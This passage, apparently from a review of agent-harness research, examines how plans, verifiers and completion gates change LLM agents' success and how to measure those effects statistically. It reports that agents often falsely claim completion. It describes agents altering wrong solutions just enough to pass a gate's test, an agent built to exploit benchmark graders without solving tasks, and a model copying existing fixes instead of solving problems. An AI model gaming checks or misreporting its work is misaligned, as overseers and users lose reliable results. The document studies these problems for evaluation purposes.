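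Two models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen Turbo, account for 17 of the 19 extra successes. If either is left out, the average gain falls to about 5 points and its interval includes zero. No single model's result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level after adjusting for the testing of five models. The lowest adjusted p-value is 0.086, for Qwen Turbo. The overall interval is a 90% interval, and the lower end of a 95% interval would be roughly zero.

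The gain was 13.0 points on the more complex tasks, which account for 16 of the 19 extra successes, and 2.1 points on the simpler ones. This is plausible, because an agent has more to forget or do in the wrong order on a long task. The researchers measured complexity by the number of actions, their dependencies and the number of different tools, but all three measures divided the tasks into the same two groups, so the results are a single exploratory finding.

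The other experiments give some support. In the second retail experiment, which shares some models with the first, five of six models did better with the real plan than with the sham. In the pilot study on airline tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 25 points across 12 pairs, another model gained 8 points, two showed no difference and one did worse.

### What the author of the plans knew

Nobody recorded what information the author had while writing the plans. The software rejected plans that contained certain field names or long passages from the hidden parts of a task, which would catch direct copying but not paraphrasing.

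The plan for the bottle and the lamp tells the agent to prefer a lamp with an AC adapter, then one with a battery, then one with USB power, and what to do if the customer revises the request. An agent would normally learn these things by talking to the customer. If whoever wrote the plan had read the customer's hidden instructions, part of the 7-point gain came from advance information rather than planning.

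The study's costs also leave out the work of writing the plans. A company could write a plan by hand for a common type of request, but not for every customer.

Self-written plans avoid both problems, but their results were less consistent. Overall success was 5 points higher than with no plan, though only two of the four models, Qwen Turbo and Doubao Pro, improved. Compared with no plan, self-written plans increased token use by 6–37%, depending on the model, while the real plans slightly reduced it for all four.

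### What the final verifier changed

The final verifier was deliberately simple. After a run ended normally, the harness gave the agent's own model up to eight recent messages, each cut to 300 characters. If the model's reply contained the word "INCOMPLETE", the harness rejected the result. The verifier couldn't look at the database, and the agent had no chance to fix a rejected result.

| Retail runs with the verifier | Accepted | Rejected | Did not end normally | Total |
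|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76 | 16 | 0 | 92 |
| Incorrect | 48 | 83 | 6 | 137 |

Without the rejections, 131 of the 229 runs (57.2%) would have been false passes, compared with 48 (21.0%) with them. The share of accepted results that were correct rose from 41% to 61%, so about four in ten accepted results were still wrong.

Agents in the verifier arm succeeded in 40.2% of runs, 2.3 percentage points more than agents with no support. The verifier can't have caused this difference, because it ran after the oracle had scored the work. The likely causes are chance and a slightly different mix of runs.

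The 57.2% probably overstates how often the agents made false claims. The researchers treated a run as a claim of completion whenever the agent or the customer ended the conversation normally, whatever the agent had said. An agent that told the customer it couldn't help could therefore count as a false pass, and catching it would count as a success for the verifier. Under this rule, 137 of the 146 incorrect runs with no support (94%) were false passes. Advani's phrase search, which covered other models, found a claim of completion in only 47% of failed retail runs.

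The verifier helped weak models most. It reduced false passes by 70 points for Qwen Turbo and 56 points for GLM-4 Flash, but by only 10 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 6 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and neither DeepSeek reduction is clearly different from zero. The two DeepSeek models succeeded most often without support, so they had fewer false passes to prevent.

Even a gate that always refused would look good with GLM-4 Flash, because it would have prevented every false pass and withheld only four correct results in 48 runs.

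In the airline pilot, the verifier caught the same share of incorrect runs (25 of 41) but also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones. The sample is small, but a verifier that rejects 41% of correct runs would be hard to use without someone to review the rejections.

### The full stack

Adding components did not increase success. The table shows the results of the second retail experiment, including those for two components that the researchers also tested alone.

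| Arm | Runs | Correct (%) | False passes (%) | Cost per run (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 235 | 37.9 | 58.3 | 1.36 |
| Sham plan | 235 | 38.3 | 59.6 | 1.44 |
| Real plan | 237 | 48.1 | 50.2 | 1.35 |
| Checker with repairs | 235 | 36.2 | 57.0 | 2.68 |
| Rules for tool calls | 234 | 41.9 | 56.8 | 1.47 |
| Final verifier | 229 | 40.2 | 21.0 | 1.64 |
| Full stack | 142 | 35.9 | 18.3 | 7.39 |

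The full stack had a lower success rate than no support, even though it included the plans that worked so well alone. Missing data may partly explain this. GLM-4 Air, for example, has 48 runs with no support but only six with the full stack, so the two rates come from different mixes of models.

DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in 60.4% of runs with no support, 70.8% with the real plan and 38.3% with the full stack. Missing data can't explain the drop with the full stack, since the model has 47 runs in that condition and 48 with no support. Its full-stack runs also ended normally less often, 77% of the time instead of 96%. Something in the full stack seems to have hindered the agent, but the experiment doesn't show which part. The checker with repairs is one possible cause, since it doubled the cost when used alone and brought no clear gain.

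### When a check is worth more than a plan

A plan mainly adds correct results, and a verifier mainly prevents false passes. Which is worth more depends on what each outcome is worth to the user. Zhang, Xu and Chen combine the two in a formula for the value of a component, compared with no support:

value = *V* × (rise in success rate) + *L* × (fall in false-pass rate) − added cost

Here *V* is the value of a correct result and *L* is the loss from a false pass. With the rates in the table above, and ignoring the tiny differences in cost, this gives:

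- Real plan: 0.102*V* + 0.081*L*
- Final verifier: 0.023*V* + 0.373*L*

The plan and the verifier are equally good when *L*, the cost of a false pass, is about 0.27 times *V*, the value of a correct result. If a correct result is worth $10, the verifier is better once a false pass costs more than $2.71.

This version of the formula overstates the verifier's benefit because it counts a correct result as a success even if the verifier rejected it. A user who never receives the result gets little from it. Only 76 of the 229 runs in the verifier arm (33.2%) were both correct and accepted, which is 4.7 points below the rate with no support. Counting only those runs as successes moves the threshold to about 0.51*V*.

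The next table shows the gain per run over no support if a correct result is worth $10.

| A false pass costs | Real plan | Final verifier, all correct work | Final verifier, accepted correct work only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1.10 | $0.60 | −$0.10 |
| $5 | $1.43 | $2.09 | $1.40 |
| $20 | $2.64 | $7.69 | $7.00 |

The verifier makes outcomes worse overall when false passes do little harm, but it is clearly the better choice when a false pass does twice as much harm as a success does good, regardless of how the work it withholds is counted.

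These thresholds are only illustrative because the arms contain different mixes of models and tasks, and the calculation assumes that every correct run without a verifier was accepted. The researchers' analysis matches runs by task and gives each model equal weight, and using its figures raises the first threshold from 0.27*V* to about 0.39*V*. The formula also leaves out the cost of writing plans and of having people review rejected work.

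In this analysis, the full stack adds little benefit over the verifier alone. In the matched runs, the full stack prevented false passes in 49.8% of cases, while the verifier alone prevented them in 48.4% and added one-twelfth as much cost.

No arm combined a real plan with a final verifier and nothing else. If the verifier had rejected the same shares of correct and incorrect work in the real-plan arm as in the verifier-only arm, about 40% of runs would have ended in accepted correct work and 18% in false passes. Both figures would be better than those for the verifier alone, but nobody has tested this.

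### Other ablations from 2026

Three other studies removed or added checks in very different settings.

Du, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From VLM Planners to Robotic Agents*, tested a harness in which GPT-5.6 looks at camera images and chooses commands for a smaller model that moves a robot arm. An automatic process had revised the harness after failed attempts, adding planning guidance, criteria for judging whether a step was complete, and control rules that reject inconsistent commands. The researchers then removed one type of revision at a time.

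In *A3D*, Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues (2026) built agents that turn parts of scientific programs into chip designs. Their ablation covers one stage, in which the agents rewrite a function so that chip-design software can process it. The researchers started with a single agent and added one layer at a time. A run counted as a success only if the new code compiled, it produced the right outputs and the design software could process it.

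*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) saves procedures for web tasks as notebooks that mix written instructions with code. Gates check the state of the page before and after each step. If the code for a step no longer works, the agent follows the written instructions instead.

| Setting and component | Success without it (%) | Success with it (%) | Runs without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
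| Robot: planning guidance | 55 | 65 | 60 / 60 |
| Robot: specific completion criteria | 55 | 65 | 60 / 60 |
| Robot: control rules | 45 | 65 | 60 / 60 |
| Chip code: split among six specialist agents | 32.0 | 57.5 | 75 / 73 |
| Chip code: tools for routine code changes | 57.5 | 75.0 | 73 / 60 |
| Chip code: a verifier for each specialist | 75.0 | 96.7 | 60 / 30 |
| Web: gates around each step | 32.6 | 38.4 | 258 / 258 |

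In every row, results were better with the component, but the evidence is uneven. The robot test used six tasks with ten attempts each, and the researchers picked tasks that showed the faults the revisions were meant to fix. A difference of 10 points is six of the 60 runs, which could easily be chance. If a task had no revision of the type under test, the researchers reused its result from the full version. The effects also varied by task. Replacing the specific completion criteria with a general reminder to recheck raised success on one task from two runs in ten to five.

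The chip-design gains are much larger, but they come from a single function. Nallathambi and colleagues also added the layers in a fixed order, so the results don't show how much the verifiers would help an agent without the tools.

The gates' 5.8-point gain on the web tasks amounts to about 15 tasks, and the intervals for the two versions overlap. Each version went through the tasks once and learned along the way, so an early success or failure could affect later tasks. El Hattami and colleagues describe the result as diagnostic evidence that the components are useful, not as an estimate of their effect across the benchmark.

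### Where the results agree

Checks raise success most clearly when the agent can act on them. In the chip-design test, the verifiers sent work back to the specialists, and success rose by almost 22 points. The verifiers and the specialists used the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, so a check doesn't always need a stronger or different model to be useful. Each verifier had a narrow job, such as looking for leftovers from one kind of code change.

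The robot's control rules also helped, because they could reject a bad command before the arm moved. In one task, the robot had to move a cube back and forth between two targets. If a command named the right-hand target but pointed to the wrong side of the image, a rule rejected it. Without the control rules, the robot's successes on this task fell from ten out of ten runs to five.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) reports the same pattern for a system that plans the operation of machines with several parts. The full version, which replans when it can't turn a plan into a working controller, reached 76.4% to 87.9% success with three models. The version without replanning did worst of all the versions tested with every model.

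Checking a plan before the run helped less than checking actions during it. *Soteria* (2026) tested both on the airline tasks of *τ²-bench*, counting a run as a success only if it broke no rules. Formally verifying the plan raised success from 44% to 46% with GPT-5.4-mini and left it at 32% with a Gemini model. When the developers also split the plans into smaller ones and added a monitor that enforced the rules at each step, success reached 60% and 62%. The smaller plans account for some of that rise, but the monitor removed all the remaining violations.

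Guidance from people who knew the task was more dependable than plans the models wrote for themselves. The developers of the chip-design agents chose the six-part split, which nearly doubled the success rate. The robot's planning guidance came from an automatic process, but that process had first studied failed runs of the same kind of task. One of the most useful pieces of guidance was that the robot's left appears on the right of the camera image. Without the planning guidance, the robot succeeded in one run in ten, down from five, on a task that depended on directions.

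By contrast, Afoud and Wu found that adding a planner to their agent with checks made it worse. Their two versions without checks answered none of ten questions, while the version with checks but no planner answered eight and declined to answer the other two. The pilot used only five different questions and one small model. The versions with checks also had other changes to the agent's loop, such as rules about repeated actions, so the checks may not have caused all of the improvement.

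Some checks are valuable mainly because they prevent damage. In the web tests, the gates' effect on success was uncertain, but updates to saved procedures broke something that had worked before in 3.3% of cases with the gates, compared with 18.6% without them. The version with gates also used 36,000 tokens on maintenance per successful task, compared with 45,000 for the version without them.

Verifiers can also cost more than they save. The chip-design verifiers raised the average cost of a run from $4.07 to $7.33 and the cost per success from $5.43 to $7.58, so each additional success cost about $15. That is cheap if an engineer would otherwise spend an hour on a failed run, but not if the harness can detect the failure itself and retry.

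## Why are the effects hard to measure?

Most planning and completion checks change an agent's success rate by a few percentage points, and other parts of an experiment can change it by just as much. Runs with the same setup give different results, oracles grade some work incorrectly, and strong models make few errors for a check to catch. Checks also overlap, so removing an effective one may not change the success rate. Each problem has a remedy, but most remedies require extra runs.

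### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40% of runs without a check and 45% with it. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, with a test at the 5% significance level. The number of runs needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The formula gives about 1,530 runs per arm. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many runs. The comparison of components by Zhang, Xu and Chen had at most 237 runs per arm. With that many independent, unmatched runs, a test has at least 80% power only for differences of about 13 percentage points or more.

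Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number. Only pairs in which one version succeeds and the other fails help to separate the two. If *d* is the share of such pairs and δ is the difference in success rates, the number of pairs needed is:

pairs = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

If the two runs disagree in a fifth of pairs, only the version with the check succeeds in 12.5% of pairs, and only the version without it succeeds in 7.5%. The formula then gives about 625 pairs, or 1,250 runs. Matching reduces the number of runs needed because some tasks are easy or hard for both versions. If the two runs in a pair were unrelated, 49% of pairs would disagree and matching would not reduce that number.

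### Why new tasks are worth more than reruns

Both formulas assume independent observations, and reruns of one task are not independent. An agent that solves a task once will probably solve it again. If it runs each of *T* tasks *m* times, the results carry as much information about its general success rate as this many single runs on different tasks:

T × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The correlation ρ is 0 if the task makes no difference to the result and 1 if every rerun gives the same result.

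Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, with three attempts under each set of conditions. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of single attempts. It passed at least one of three attempts 75.1% of the time and all three 48.8% of the time. These figures imply that two attempts at the same task both pass 53.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% if they were independent. The correlation is therefore about 0.63, which gives:

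| Runs of each of 100 tasks | Total runs | Equivalent single runs on different tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 133 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 151 |
| No limit | No limit | 160 |

A matched comparison runs the same tasks with and without the check, so the difficulty of each task largely cancels out. But a check may help on some tasks and do harm on others, and reducing the uncertainty about which kind is more common requires new tasks rather than reruns of the same ones.

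Rerunning a fixed set of tasks is the right way to find out which of two agents is better on those tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed part of SWE-bench, takes about nine full passes per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The result would apply to those 500 tasks and might not carry over to others.

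The usual remedy is to calculate intervals by resampling whole tasks. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) used this method to compare three harness designs. Each round drew questions at random, with repeats allowed, and kept all the attempts at each drawn question under all three designs. The gap between the best and worst design was then recalculated. The middle 95% of the gaps from 5,000 rounds formed the interval. Resampling whole tasks matters when there are few of them, as in the planning experiment by Zhang, Xu and Chen, where 265 pairs came from 23 tasks.

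A single task can also create an apparent lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a lead of 0.054 for one configuration on a family of tasks. One task contributed an advantage of 0.300, and there were no repeated runs to test it.

### Differences between identical runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured this noise by running six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times at each of two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. An agent's highest and lowest scores at the same temperature differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness, because rounding and the way servers group requests still differ between runs.

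Small differences between runs grow because each token the model writes becomes part of the context for the next. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it looked in a single file and later put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

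On a single task, random variation between runs can be larger than the differences between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had six pairings of agent and model each try 52 times to improve a program that predicts flight delays. Results varied more between runs of a typical pairing than between the averages of the six pairings. In comparisons based on three runs, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28–44% of the time, and a reliable comparison would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each pairing. However, keeping the best of three results that followed the task's rules reliably gave a better program than a single attempt.

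An inexpensive safeguard is to rerun one arm unchanged, which shows how many outcomes change by chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three coding harnesses and then repeated the runs. Switching harness changed about as many task outcomes as a rerun did. A study of a done-gate can make the same comparison by running the agent twice without the gate. If adding the gate changes 90 outcomes out of 500 and a plain rerun changes 85, the number of changed outcomes is no evidence that the gate works, though the gate may still turn more failures into passes than passes into failures.

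### Machines and set-up errors

The computers that run the test can affect the score too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compared Terminal-Bench 2.0 results for the same Claude model and harness at six levels of computing resources. The strictest level killed a task's environment as soon as it exceeded the recommended memory. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than at the strictest level.

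Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes, which fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, and did not clearly change the success rate. Above that level, agents could also use more demanding methods, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites. A completion check that runs tests also needs memory and time, so resource limits could determine whether it appears to help.

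Anthropic recommends stating both the resources each task is guaranteed and the limit at which the system stops it. It also recommends being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the set-ups match. The effect of resources depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points.

A configuration error can look like an ordinary failure. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) gave seven harnesses the same six-step job in a code repository. In one configuration, the tool server started with a mistyped credential, so the code-hosting service rejected all its calls. The run partly completed the job at a normal cost, and the fault showed up only in the agent's closing message. With that configuration counted as a failure, more than 40% of the money spent on runs using that type of tool connection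 went to failed runs. After the researchers fixed the credential and repeated the runs, the share was 12.9%.

The same researchers found that agents often ignored the tools being tested. In an earlier experiment, agents used only the assigned tools in just six of 21 runs. Researchers testing a planning or completion check should likewise confirm from the trajectories that the plan reached the model and that the check ran.

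### Oracles that make mistakes

Random oracle errors make a check look less useful than it is. If the oracle passes a share *a* of correct work and a share *b* of incorrect work, and these shares are the same in both arms, then:

measured difference = (a − b) × true difference

If a grader passes 85% of successful runs and 5% of failed ones, a true gain of 5 percentage points in the success rate appears as 4. Detecting the gain then takes about 2,330 runs per arm instead of 1,530.

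Errors on this scale are realistic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have; one test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. The audit targeted problems that models often fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems.

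OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory, and it recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, so they passed incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

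An agent can also score well on some benchmarks without doing the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to exploit weaknesses in scoring. It scored about 100% on six benchmarks, 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without solving any tasks. The researchers blamed poor separation between the agent and the system that grades it. They showed that such exploits are possible but did not measure how often ordinary agents use them.

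The coding company Cursor found that in ordinary runs of SWE-bench Pro, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions came from retrieving the existing fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the repository's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A comparison of planning checks on the unsealed version would partly measure how well agents look up answers.

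An oracle's requirements can also change which harness looks best. In the restaurant task from *ShellBench*, Koc and colleagues found that 522 of 531 attempts chose the right venue, but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because they did not name the files behind the choice. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this omission alone caused failure in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and one of nine in OpenClaw. When the researchers removed the criteria about sources and outdated information from all tasks, Codex moved from fourth to first among the five harnesses.

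Most of those tasks also relied on a language model as judge. It agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of 278 sampled decisions, but the reviewers confirmed only 64 of its 80 failing verdicts. In a separate test, the judge graded 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the three leading models in the comparison, so it may have made some of the same errors when judging as when doing the tasks.

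People who don't know which arm a result came from should therefore check a sample of passes and failures from each arm. They can then estimate *a* and *b* and see whether these differ between the arms. If they do, oracle errors can create a false difference between the arms' results.

### A gate that uses the oracle's test

The errors will differ between the arms if the gate and the oracle use the same test. Suppose the test passes some wrong solutions. With the gate on, the agent gets another chance whenever a solution fails the test. It fixes some solutions properly and changes others just enough to pass, without making them correct.

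| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 50 |
| Wrong, but passes the test | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong and fails the test | 50 | 30 |
| Measured success | 50% | 70% |
| True success | 40% | 50% |

In this invented example, the measured gain is 20 points, twice the true gain. The measured false-pass rate is zero because the oracle passes all the work the gate accepts, but 20 of the 70 accepted results are actually wrong.

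The same bias appears in a weaker form if the gate runs only some of the oracle's tests, or if the gate and oracle are closely related models. The remedy is a set of tests that neither the agent nor the gate ever uses, like the held-out tests in *SpecBench*.

### When there is little left to catch

A check can raise success only in runs that would otherwise fail. Suppose a check catches 60% of failures, the agent repairs half of those, and no correct work suffers. The benefit then depends on how often the agent already succeeds:

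| Success without the check | Success with the check | Gain (points) | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 58% | 18 | About 120 |
| 80% | 86% | 6 | About 610 |
| 95% | 96.5% | 1.5 | About 2,830 |

The check is equally good in all three rows, so Goal-Autopilot's null result on easy tasks doesn't show that its checks are useless. Every run on those tasks succeeded with or without the gate.

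Benchmarks can reach this ceiling quickly. On Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) leaderboard, the best agent had reached 87.6% by 1 October, and the company no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* deals with the problem by keeping only tasks that a mix of leading agents solves in at most six of 18 trials.

Selecting hard tasks brings two risks. Some tasks look hard because their tests are broken, as the SWE-bench audits showed, so *Harbor-Index* also audits its tasks repeatedly. Others look hard because the agents were unlucky in the first trials, and scores on those will rise on a second attempt even without a check. The arms with and without the check therefore both need new runs after the tasks are selected.

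### Whether stronger models need fewer checks

If better models make fewer errors, developers might be able to drop checks as models improve. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) supports this for harnesses that strong models build for weaker ones. Its 72 runs showed less room for improvement as the weaker model got better, and more risk of disturbing work that was already correct.

Results are mixed on whether the choice of harness affects stronger models less. *RoadmapBench* (2026) tested models on long software upgrades in two harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6's two scores were within 0.9 points of each other, while weaker models' scores differed by 3 to 10 points. Starace predicted the same pattern before running his tests, but his results contradicted it. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a 28-point gap between its best and worst harness designs, the largest of the five models.

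That 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest design also had a different web tool from the other two, so planning may not explain the whole gap. The two studies also compared different things. Starace's more complex designs added a planner, and one also had a reviewer, while the harnesses in *RoadmapBench* differed mainly in how the model calls its tools.

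The benefit of a check can also depend on the model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka describe an ablation with four open models in which planning improved accuracy for the weaker models and mainly saved money for the stronger ones. A study that measured only accuracy would miss the savings.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tested an exit gate with two small models. Removing the gate made no clear difference for the 9-billion-parameter model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, removing the gate did not lower the score on the tasks used during development, but it lowered the score on new tasks by 0.077. A developer who tested only on the development tasks would have seen no reason to keep the gate.

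*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of 11 coding harnesses but does not benchmark them. One harness has about 100 lines of code, and its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified are in the same range as those of harnesses a thousand times its size. But the scores come from different models and dates, so they don't isolate the effect of the harness. When the model changes, developers who want to know whether a check is still worth using have to test the new model with and without it.

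### Pairings of model and harness

A check may affect two models of similar strength differently. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models in five harnesses, with 53,100 runs in total. The table shows the pass rates of the three leading models, in percent.

| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 55.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 65.3 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
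| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0 | 62.6 | 64.7 | 63.6 | 53.2 |

GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in Pi but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Two researchers who each used a different one of these harnesses would have disagreed about which model scored higher.

Averaging over weak and strong models hides how much the harness and its pairing with the model matter. Among the 11 models tested in every harness, which ranged from very weak to very strong, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, the harness for 0.4%, and the particular pairing, together with noise, for 4.0%. Among the five best models, the model accounted for 65.6%, the harness for 16.5%, and the pairing with noise for 17.9%.

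In coding tests, too, a harness's effect depends on the model. Liu and Han found that the OpenCode harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) found that a single prompt asking models to help users check their answers raised one model to the top score for such help and had no measurable effect on another.

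Harnesses often differ more in token use than in success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found differences of at most 8 points in pass rate but a 40-fold difference in token use. In the comparison by Alier Forment and colleagues, a typical completed run used 14,660 input tokens in the harness that used the fewest and 288,808 in the one that used the most, about 20 times as many. Repeats of the same configuration typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so noise cannot explain this gap.

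None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a planning or completion check, because switching harnesses also changes the prompts, tools and limits. To measure that effect, a researcher has to turn the check on and off within one harness and repeat the test with several models.

### Overlapping checks

Even a clean ablation can mislead if two checks catch the same errors. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of runs, and each of two checks would raise this to 65% by catching the same mistakes:

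| | Without check B | With check B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without check A** | 50% | 65% |
| **With check A** | 65% | 65% |

Suppose an ablation removes one check at a time from the full system and finds no effect from removing either check A or check B. A developer might then remove both and lose 15 points. The check for invented receipts in Evidence-Carrying Termination was a similar case.

Conversely, two components can be effective only when combined. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, adding a ledger alone to the 9-billion-parameter model made no clear difference. Adding both the ledger and a file of lessons raised the score by 0.076 on development tasks and 0.092 on new ones.

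A factorial design tests every combination of components, such as the four in the table. It measures the average effect of each check and the interaction, which is how much the effect of one check depends on the other. In the example, A adds 15 points without B and none with B, so its average effect is 7.5 points and the interaction is −15. The design is efficient because every run helps estimate both average effects. Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

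The number of combinations doubles with each added component, so testing all combinations of four components takes 16 arms. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) used a half-size design with eight. One such design tests the system with no components, with all four, and with each of the six possible pairs. This separates each component's average effect from interactions between pairs. But it can't distinguish the interaction between components A and B from the one between C and D, so finding out which pair interacts takes more arms.

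Researchers also need to state which parts of the harness they left in place. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) switches off planning by removing the instructions, reminders and planning tool together, but keeps a detector for stuck agents in every arm. The result therefore applies to planning support in a harness that already has such a detector. The model can still plan on its own when that support is removed.

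Single-component ablations are still a reasonable first step because they require relatively few runs. *SHarP* (2026) disables one module at a time, records the change in success and token use, and uses the results to decide which modules to remove. It found substantial redundancy in existing harnesses. Retesting the harness after each removal would show whether a check that overlapped with the removed module had become necessary.

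The harness can measure how much the checks overlap, with no extra agent runs, by applying every check to the same finished work and recording the verdicts without acting on them. This shows which errors only one check catches, but not what the agent would have done after a rejection.

### A minimum set of results to report

The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a study of a done-gate. The figures in the second column are invented.

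| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Difference between the arms | Gate on or off, with the same prompts, tools and token allowance (for a plan, also a sham plan) |
| Versions and dates | Exact versions of the model, harness and benchmark; both arms run in random order over the same week |
| Machine limits | 4 GB of memory guaranteed, 12 GB maximum, 60 minutes per run |
| Tasks and runs | 400 tasks, two runs of each in both arms |
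| Effect on success | From 44% to 46%; interval from resampling whole tasks, −2 to +6 points |
| Unchanged rerun | 43% in a second set of runs without the gate |
| All outcomes with the gate | 344 released verified successes, 72 false passes, 24 correct results withheld, 216 false completions caught, 144 stalls |
| All outcomes without the gate | 352 verified successes, 312 false completions, 136 stalls |
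| Oracle errors | Tests the gate never used; blind review of 100 results per arm found 6 wrong verdicts without the gate and 7 with it |
| What the gate did | 240 final rejections; another check also failed in 150 of them |
| Cost | $0.41 per run without the gate and $0.52 with it; $0.93 and $1.21 per released verified success |
| Excluded runs | Nine machine crashes, all repeated |

A study of several models needs to report these figures for each model, because the gate may help some models and harm others, and an average would not show this.
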